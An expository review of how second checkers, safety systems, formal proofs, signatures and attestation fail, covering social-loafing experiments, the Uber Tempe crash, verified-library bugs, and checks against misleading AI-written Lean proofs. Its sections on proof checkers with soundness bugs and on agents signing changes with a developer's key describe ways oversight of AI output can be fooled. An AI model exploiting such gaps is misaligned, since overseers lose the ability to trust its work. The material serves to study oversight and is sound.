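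Hardly any of the evidence tests whether good components raise trust in a faulty one. Keller and Rice's finding that people form one estimate for the whole system implies that they do, since a single estimate for two unequal aids must be too high for the worse one. But most of these experiments tested whether a faulty component lowers trust in a good one. In the eight-gauge experiment, seven aids were always perfect, so there was no way to compare trust in a faulty aid among perfect ones with trust in the same aid among faulty ones. The oxygen-mask, rental-car and swarm studies varied only what had failed.

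Lopez and colleagues' experiment had no such comparison either, but its results give little sign of upward spread. The living room's ratings fell to between 21 and 24 even though its three neighbours were perfect. If good components make a bad one look worse by contrast, they could even keep people from overtrusting it, but only if people notice the failures. The students in this experiment heard about every failure.

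Short experiments are also better at detecting distrust than trust. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. If trust in a strong component spreads similarly slowly, an hour in the laboratory may be too short to detect it, whereas a single failure can change ratings at once.

A direct test would give every participant the same 70% reliable aid. Some participants would use it alongside perfect aids, and the rest alongside other 70% reliable aids. Some of its errors would be hidden from participants, as they are in real work. The test would need to record how often people check the aid as well as how much they trust it, because a developer may stop checking a weak component if she thinks a proof or a second checker protects against its errors, even if she trusts the component no more than before.

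## Do people check less carefully when someone or something else also checks?

Many hospitals have a second person check a medicine before a patient receives it, control rooms often have two operators watching the same process, and some laws require two people to confirm a machine's result. The reasoning comes from engineering. If a component fails one time in ten, two doing the same job both fail only one time in a hundred, provided their failures are unrelated. But unlike a component, a person who knows that a colleague or a robot is checking the same thing may put in less effort, and then each check is worse than it would have been alone.

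Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. According to a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, cited in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people loaf more when nobody can tell their contribution from anyone else's, when their partner is good at the job, when the partner's work duplicates theirs, and when the task seems unimportant. The effect occurs even in groups of two.

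A second code reviewer usually meets the first three conditions. If the program runs well, nobody can tell whether she read the code. She reads the same lines as the first reviewer, who has probably already caught most of the errors.

The presence of others can also make people work harder. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when someone else is present, and a 2012 experiment by Riether and colleagues found the same effect when a robot was present. People may also compete if everyone can see who did what. So it's hard to predict whether a second checker will raise or lower the first one's effort.

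### Two people watching one process

In a simulated control-room task, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation cross-checked it less than people working alone, and were more likely to overlook its failures. But the people working alone checked nearly everything, so pairs had almost no room to do better and the experiment couldn't show whether two people were any safer than one.

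Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, ran a follow-up experiment to find out. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes on three tasks at once. They ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves, and supervised a program that diagnosed 144 reaction chambers, one after another. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to open two readings within a few seconds. Some participants worked alone. Others first met a partner, who then monitored the same chambers from behind a partition. The researchers told these participants that only the pair's joint result would count. The program never made a mistake, although the researchers had said that it might.

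People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses (78%), while people with a partner checked 85 (59%). The gap grew during the session because people working alone began to check slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. Partners could not see or talk to each other, so nobody had evidence that the other person was doing the work. The two groups did not differ measurably in their reported motivation or in how well they thought they had done.

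At least one partner checked 125 of the 144 diagnoses (87%). If both had kept to the 78% rate of people working alone and had skipped diagnoses independently, the pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the 25 extra checks that a second person should have added. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the gain entirely, because the difference between the pairs' 125 checks and the 112 by people working alone was not statistically significant. That is a lot to conclude from 36 people, who can have formed only about nine pairs. However, the pairs' lead came mostly in the first eight minutes and nearly vanished after that, so over a full shift it might be smaller than the average in this study.

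The 2016 experiment included no failures, so it could measure only how often people checked. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the pair made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As pairs, they did no better than one person. This is plausible. If someone working alone catches 80% of failures, a 25% drop leaves each partner catching 60%, and the pair would catch 84% if their misses were unrelated. That four-point advantage could easily disappear if partners tend to miss the same failures.

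Other pairs in the 2018 experiments expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked the automation about as often as people working alone and caught about as many of its failures, and together the two partners did better than one person. Both kinds of pair did the same tasks and worked with a partner, so neither a heavier workload nor distraction by the partner can explain why only the pairs not expecting individual feedback checked less. The most likely explanation is that people put in less effort when nobody will know what they contributed.

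Adding more people may eventually make monitoring worse, as Sagan argued in 2004 about nuclear security forces. Suppose one watcher catches 90% of failures, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, close to the loss Sagan considered. Together, two watchers then catch 94% and three catch about the same, but four catch 91% and five catch only 83%, which is worse than one person alone. In the 2016 experiment, a single partner lowered the rate of checking by 19 points. But the Berlin experiments tested only pairs, and a third or fourth colleague might make less difference than the first.

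### Checking what someone else has already checked

In those experiments both partners worked at the same time, but often the second person starts after the first has finished and can see how well the first person did. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and as a result missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

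A partner with a good record therefore seems to affect a second checker much as an automated aid's run of successes does. Loafing and complacency are hard to separate here because the partner's record encourages both.

Evidence from hospitals is less clear. A Human Reliability article on medication checks cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking, though double checking may still help. The article also distinguishes independent checks, where two people verify the information separately, from primed checks, where the first person passes on information that may bias the second. A developer who reviews a change that already carries a colleague's approval is making a primed check.

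### After a reliable robot

A robot can also be the first checker. In an early test, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls. Those with a robot partner tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags as they did alone, and just as accurately.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch used a task that made lapses of attention easier to detect. They asked 42 students to look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Each image was blurry except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board the student uncovered and for how long. Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around defects, and had to find anything the robot had missed. The robot's inspection was staged,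 and the researchers had chosen the marks.

The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. On average, students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

Students with and without the robot put in about the same visible effort. On average, both groups uncovered around 90% of each board. Both also sped up with practice, from about 25 minutes for the first block to about 15 for the last, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the window as before but paid less attention to what it revealed. This is an inference from the missed defects, because the circuit-board experiment did not measure attention directly. The same may have happened to the life-support students who opened every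 reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display showing which mode the automation was in but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

How much did the second check still add? The figures for the last block, with its 24 defects, are:

| Who checked | Defects found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
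| Robot alone | 19 | 5 |
| Student alone (average over all blocks) | 19.3 | 4.7 |
| Robot, then student, as measured | 22.3 | 1.7 |
| Robot, then student, at the solo detection rate | 23.2 | 0.8 |

The last row shows the prediction from multiplying the two miss rates. The robot missed 5 of 24 defects, or 20.8%, and students working alone missed 15.4% of those five. Multiplying gives 3.2% of the 24, or 0.8 defects. Students working after the robot missed 34% of the five, which left 7.1% of the 24, or 1.7 defects. The second check caught two thirds of the defects the robot had missed, but it left more than twice as many as predicted. Because both groups faced the same five defects, the gap can't be due to the robot missing the hard ones.

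Even so, the robot and a student together missed fewer than two of the 96 defects across all four blocks, assuming that the student kept the robot's correct marks. A student working alone missed about 19.

The evidence for the drop in detection is fairly thin. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. Cymek and colleagues predicted a drop, but they call for a replication with more people.

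The drop may also have a cause other than social loafing. By the last block, students working alone had found nearly 60 defects, whereas those with the robot had gone through 240 boards without seeing an unmarked defect. Those with the robot therefore had less practice at finding defects and little reason to expect unmarked ones, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. They might have missed just as many if the marks had come from software that nobody called a partner. Adding a group that expected individual feedback would help separate the explanations. If feedback closed the gap, as it did in 2018, loafing would be the better explanation.

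### The Tempe crash

Organisations, too, can come to depend on one safeguard while weakening others. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and a single operator behind the wheel was supervising it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had removed or restricted several safeguards that might have prevented the crash.

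| Safeguard | State at the time of the crash | Uber's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's driving system was on | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| Emergency braking by Uber's driving system | No braking and no alert for the first second of an emergency, then hard braking only if it could still prevent a collision | False alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres |
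| A second operator in the passenger seat | Gone for about five months | A new tablet made it easier to record events, and Uber could run more cars |

That left the remaining operator to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on the tablet, which had been the second operator's job.

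The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, delayed its response for one second, as designed, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. That was too late for any driver to use the alert, so the design depended on the operator seeing the danger unaided. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only about a second before impact.

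The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and calls it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the driving system in control, so she'd had plenty of time to come to trust it. But she put the phone in place before the drive began, and it isn't clear from the evidence whether she did so because she trusted the car, because she was bored, or both. She can't have been loafing on a fellow operator, because she no longer had one.

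The NTSB thinks a second operator would have helped, both by keeping watch and by reminding the driver of her duties. The Berlin experiments give some reason for doubt, since two people with the same duty may each do less of it. But when Uber used two operators, they had different jobs, which should reduce loafing, and a colleague in the next seat would have noticed the driver watching a television show.

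Uber could also have noticed it through a camera that filmed the operator throughout the drive. Supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, but they still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In the 2018 Berlin experiments, people kept up their effort when they expected individual feedback, but Uber's operators had little reason to expect any.

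Volvo's automatic braking would have worked whether or not anyone was watching the road. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Operators who knew that the factory brakes were on might have watched the road even less, but as with the circuit boards, an extra safeguard can prevent more harm than the lost attention causes.

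The technical conflict that had kept Volvo's system off was also solvable. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. It had also put a second person back in the car.

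## What do formal proofs and cryptographic checks leave for people to check?

Formal proofs and digital signatures avoid the lapses of attention that weaken a second human check, because a computer verifies them in the same way every time. But people still have to decide what to prove and what to sign. A proof about a program means what its reader thinks only if four conditions hold:

- The specification describes what the reader wants from the program.
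- The proof's assumptions about the hardware, the surrounding software and any attackers are true.
- The software that checks the proof is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false conclusion.
- The program that runs is the one the proof covers.

### A verified compression program

By April 2026, ten AI agents had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. Pant (2026), an Amazon engineer, said in the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the work took about a week and includes 32,000 lines of proof.

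The requirement in plain language was that decompressing compressed data should return the original data. The agents proved that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than 1 GiB, or 1,073,741,824 bytes. The plain-language version has no size limit, so someone who read only that might assume that the proof covered a 2 GiB backup. The program may well handle such a file correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Slides from Lean (2026) show a later version of the theorem in which the fixed limit has become one that the caller chooses.

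The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the program makes data smaller, since a program that returned all data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. It applies only to data that the program compressed itself, so it doesn't protect against malicious files from elsewhere. The project's other proofs cover the compression format, but none covers the module that opens ZIP archives.

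That omission mattered when a programmer had an AI agent attack the code, as kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case signs that the code was verified made the agent give up early. In about 19 hours, the agent ran 105 million tests with random and malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside that code.

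One was in the archive module. A 156-byte file labeled as containing several exabytes of data makes the program request that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest number a 64-bit computer can represent, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into a 23-byte space as if it had room for n bytes, and can overwrite the memory next to it.

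Both bugs were outside the verification boundary, the line between what a proof covers and what people trust without proof. More proofs could cover the archive module. The runtime is harder to cover, because every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

Sometimes developers deliberately verify one program and ship another. Pant describes Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its specification is in Lean, but the program customers use is in Rust, a faster language for production software. Every night, Amazon runs both on about 100 million random inputs, and it releases a version only if they agree. By the formula for seeded errors, one night without a disagreement means the two probably differ on fewer than three in 100 million such inputs. This is strong evidence about ordinary requests but weaker evidence about an attacker's, because an attacker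 would search for the rare inputs on which the programs differ.

### Assumptions and side effects

In *BP*, an essay on what security proofs mean, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. A proof is about a formal model of a system, so events on the real machine can't refute it, but they can show that the model was wrong. In a row-hammer attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it remains mathematically valid after such an attack, but it no longer guarantees that the real system is secure.

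Their main example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has some of the best-known proofs of any software. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, researchers finished a proof that seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between programs that should be isolated. They warned that the proof could miss a leak through any part of the processor that seL4 never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of processor the proof was about. When seL4 switched between programs, it failed to clear a piece of processor state that one program could use to signal to another. The model of the hardware omitted that state because seL4 never used it.

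Reading exactly what a theorem states and assumes can be productive, but it takes time and skill. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it.

Murray and van Oorschot also argue that proofs have side effects. Developers may change a program to make it provable, or restrict how people use it so that the proof's assumptions hold. Changes that also stop real attacks improve security, but others may only slow the program or remove useful functions. Developers also have no reason to add protections against real attacks if the proof doesn't require them. Some changes made for a proof could even do harm. For example, the seL4 researchers introduced a new scheduler to prove that programs could not signal to each other through storage, but it might let them signal through timing instead.

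The proofs about information flow also require administrators to turn off seL4's mechanism for delivering interrupts, the signals devices send when something happens. Device drivers then have to check their devices repeatedly for new events. If an administrator turns interrupts back on, the proofs no longer apply, though the system may seem to work as before. Someone therefore has to monitor the settings as well as the code.

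Murray and van Oorschot compare P and A in a thought experiment. They don't measure the overlap for any real system, so they show that a proof might not be worth producing, but not how often that is the case.

### Signatures and attestation

The same four conditions apply to a digital signature, but its specification is much narrower. It covers only whether someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that a particular company signed them, a user must assume that the public key belongs to that company and that nobody has stolen the secret key. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, included files with valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, but someone else had made the files and signed them with keys stolen from those companies.

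Software can come from the source its signature names and still be harmful. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds inserted a backdoor into an update before the company signed it. Customers who checked the signature could correctly confirm that the update came from SolarWinds, but they could not tell from the signature that it was harmful.

Coding agents make a signature weaker evidence that a person approved a change. An agent that can use a developer's signing key can sign changes in her name whether or not she has read them.

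Hardware attestation applies the same idea to a running machine. As a computer starts, a security chip records a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software the computer loads. A remote user sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprints with a key that only genuine chips should have. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The user then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

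A match shows that the machine loaded approved software, provided the chip's key is still secret. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. A match doesn't show that the software is free of bugs, or that no attacker has taken control of it since it started. Its value also depends on the judgment of whoever approved the software. If an AI company uses attestation to show which model its server has loaded, customers can tell that the company hasn't substituted a cheaper one, but not whether the model's answers are right.

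Signatures and attestation can help with one of the conditions for a proof, though. If developers sign the version they verified, users can confirm that they have that exact version.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in verified libraries

A public dispute over the verification boundary began in February 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code and four were in verified specifications or proofs. Kobeissi sorts such failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarises in *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*.

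| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions for a particular processor behaved differently from the model | A substitute for one instruction gave wrong results on some machines |
| Code that calls the verified functions left out a check | A malformed message could crash the program |
| The specification lacked a rule that real uses need | One message could have two valid signatures, a problem for cryptocurrencies |
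| Code that joins verified parts contained a slip | Steps in the wrong order, or the wrong variable |
| The specification or proof was wrong | A proof step treated 12-bit numbers as if they fitted in one bit |

Some of the nine bugs in unverified code were serious. One made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. In hpke-rs, the 32-bit counter that numbered messages silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion of them. Repeating a number can let an eavesdropper read or forge messages. A signature check can also fail because the checker is faulty. Two more of the bugs were in code that verifies signatures, where one check was too loose and another examined the wrong data.

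One of the errors was in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them. To expand y, the official standard calculates 3329 × y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, to 3329 × y, then dividing by 2ᵈ and dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4, the number 1 should expand to (3329 + 8)/16, or 208 after dropping the remainder, but the specification gave (3329 + 1664)/16, or 312.

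The program itself used the right formula, so this error gave no user a wrong result. A completed proof would have exposed the error, because nobody can prove that a correct program matches an incorrect specification. The error survived because Cryspen's build settings made the proof checker accept that module without checking it. A second error, a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption, survived for the same reason.

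The third error was the claim that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. The build settings skipped that module by default because checking it was slow, but Cryspen's status page listed it as fully verified. The fourth error was a specification of multiplication that multiplied a number by itself instead of by a second number. Cryspen's proofs used that specification as an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. Even a proof checker that works perfectly can accept false conclusions if an axiom is false.

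*We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, explains the first three. The post makes a small error in claiming that the faulty formula disagrees with the standard on every input at all five compression levels. At the finest level, where d = 11, the correct number to add is 1,024, and adding 1,664 changes the rounded answer for only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. The specification was still wrong, but people also need to check claims about faulty proofs.

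### The developers' account

Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in a 12 February post, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that the guarantees from the company's proofs extend only to the verified modules. People still have to review and test the rest of the library, the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. The proofs also don't guarantee that the compiled program keeps secrets from someone who measures how long it takes to run.

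Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published its first three findings in reply the same day. His statement is literally true of the two ML-KEM specification errors, since the running code gave correct results. But it isn't much comfort if the proofs meant to guarantee those results were wrong or unchecked. Bhargavan also counts specification errors as bugs when describing HACL\*, an older library he worked on.

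The two sides also disagree about the build process. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen must verify all the code again before accepting any change, but Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated run that turned on checking for the slow modules. The false claim about 12-bit numbers supports Symbolic Software's account, because it could not have passed a full check.

Each side has an interest in the outcome. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. Cryspen uses its proofs to sell software, and Bhargavan wrote the faulty ML-KEM specification. But outsiders can settle much of the technical dispute by doing the arithmetic or reading the build settings. Cryspen also fixed several of the bugs, and its security advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them.

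Kobeissi compares Cryspen's libraries with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure in both, but the two companies manage them differently. Amazon states that it has verified only parts of its library, runs the proofs automatically after every change, and records which functions it has verified on which processors. The documentation for s2n-bignum, one of Amazon's verified components, describes the assumptions behind its proofs and the risks if they fail. In slides about that work, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists three questions: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the models match the real systems, and whether the proof software is sound.

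Such documentation doesn't prevent errors. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, reports that verification also missed a problem in mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code in Amazon's library. But a reviewer who has an accurate record of what was proved can concentrate on the rest, whereas one who relied on Cryspen's status page would have skipped a module that nobody had checked. In Lee and See's terms, the record gives her trust more functional specificity.

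### What proofs keep out

The record of HACL\* is some of the best evidence that formal proofs are useful. Firefox and Linux use its code. Bhargavan reports that 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, alongside 1,800 lines of unverified support code. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the support code, which makes up only 1.3% of the generated program. Bhargavan is not neutral, but the maintainers of Firefox and Linux also reviewed and tested the code.

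According to kirancodes.me, a 2011 study of compilers by Yang and colleagues showed a similar pattern in CompCert, a compiler for the C language. The study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. The 105 million tests of the compression program are a third example. Proofs can rule out whole classes of error on every input the theorem covers, whereas testing can only try some of those inputs.

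Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, as saying that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation". An auditor can look for weaknesses in the proof's assumptions instead. How much less effort the auditor should spend on the verified code depends on the chance that the proof itself is flawed.

Some researchers think that a proof makes a system more reliable mainly because the people writing it have to understand every part of the system. If so, even an unfinished proof is useful. But when an AI writes the proof, people may not gain that understanding.

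### When an AI writes the proof

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category and describes four increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, has accepted this one |
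| A list of the axioms used | Reveals unproved steps and extra assumptions, including those in earlier theorems |
| lean4checker, which runs stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches code that bypassed the kernel |
| comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment | Confirms that the proof is of the statement the reader wrote, and can use a second, independent checker |

After all four checks, a reader still has to trust Lean's logic, the comparator tool and its isolated environment, and assume that no single bug affects every checker used. Specialists can examine these once for everyone, but somebody also has to check that each new theorem means what it appears to mean.

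The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026, someone used AI to help produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which made Lean display its check marks beside a tiny bogus proof. A second checker helps because a different team wrote it in another programming language, so it is unlikely to have the same bug.

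People can't replace these checkers by reading the whole proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But people can read selected parts. When Anthropic's agents produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked another agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, and they were harmless, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The comparator tool confirmed that the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

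Running the check can be difficult too. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Reading the statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Buzzard's project to teach mathematicians Lean, shows how a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but doesn't require the numbers to be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

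That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A more dangerous mistake is to state a theorem that is true but weaker than readers believe, such as one that covers only files below 1 GiB when they think it covers all files. Lean will accept a correct proof of that theorem, and people will notice the difference only if they compare the formal statement with the intended one.

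The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, gives blunter examples. Anyone can write down a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine basic arithmetic so that a trivial claim looks like a famous one. The checklist therefore requires a Lean expert to confirm the meaning of any theorem that Mathlib doesn't contain. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, so readers can compare a new proof's statement with those.

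Other theorems can require a lot of reading. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked in November 2026. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

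That evidence is good but one-sided. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a wrong definition added something that didn't belong, the theorem would still be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026 shows how much depends on reading the statement. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that results without Lean code might contain problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three of those results because of a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean is very good at catching.

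Of the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper was about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that it proved more. The code was valid, so it passed the computer's check, and a reader had to compare it with the paper to find out what it covered. When the post appeared, nobody had systematically done this and the other recommended tests for the whole collection, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

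A computer-checked proof can also differ from the paper that explains it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed the result but not the paper's argument, which mathematicians are studying to understand the result.

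## Do proofs, certificates and security marks change how much people trust?

Most people who use a verified system never see the formal theorem, so they can't compare it with the claim they care about, as a mathematician could. They see a sentence on a website, or an icon, indicating that somebody has checked something. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a message affects how much people trust an AI system and how much money they would give it to invest.

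### A formally verified financial adviser

In their online experiment, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation. The researchers gave each person one of four advisers:

- an AI called FinBot, with no information about its quality
- FinBot with a certificate for its processes from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars
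- FinBot with a formal proof that it works correctly and takes account of a customer's goals and appetite for risk
- a human, Holger Müller, trained to the standards of the chamber of commerce

People with the certified FinBot also read in its description that the certificate didn't ensure correct results, and people with the verified one read that the proof didn't ensure appropriate processes.

| | Unlabelled AI | Certified AI | Verified AI | Human |
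|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,700 | €54,500 | €56,000 | €59,700 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust and perceived dependability did not differ significantly between the three AI advisers. The verified adviser scored 0.12 points lower on trust than the unlabelled one, with a margin of error of about 0.22, so the proof is unlikely to have raised trust by more than 0.1 points.

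The differences in investment were not significant either. On average, people gave the verified adviser €4,300 more than the unlabelled one, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600. Tausch and colleagues treat the €15,000 gap between the medians as a strong hint that verification matters for investment, but the medians are a poor guide. People favoured round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can move a median a long way. The verified adviser also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%.

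The paper reports that people gave the human adviser significantly more money than the three AI advisers, pooled as one group. However, the figures for that test imply 257 participants, which matches the human and unlabelled-AI groups alone. With all three AI groups included, the gap was about €5,600 and of borderline significance.

The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better, although the study explained formal verification only briefly. It measured whether people thought they knew how the adviser worked and what its limits were, but not whether they were right. A mistaken sense of understanding could do harm, because people who think they already know a system's limits have less reason to look for them.

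Trust didn't rise, possibly because the money was imaginary, few people know what formal verification is, and some may have ignored the description. Participants may also have judged, sensibly, that a proof that the adviser follows a customer's preferences is little evidence that the investments will make money. People who trusted their adviser more did invest more, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much they invested. That is a closer link than among the army aviators, but here both measures were answers to the same questionnaire.

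### Does failure hurt a verified adviser more?

Tausch and colleagues expected a proof to backfire when the adviser failed, because people who had been led to expect too much would be more disappointed. To test this, they had half the participants read at the end of the experiment that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, or about 14% in total.

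The outcome affected trust far more than the proof or the certificate did. Dependability ratings averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, and trust differed by a similar amount. Tausch and colleagues point out that the outcome is a poor basis for judging an adviser, since participants had read that the market was partly responsible for it.

There was no clear backlash against the verified adviser. The fall in trust after a loss seemed to vary with the type of adviser (p = .038), but follow-up tests found no difference between any two types. The human adviser may have lost the most trust. Changes in mistrust and dependability did not vary with the type of adviser.

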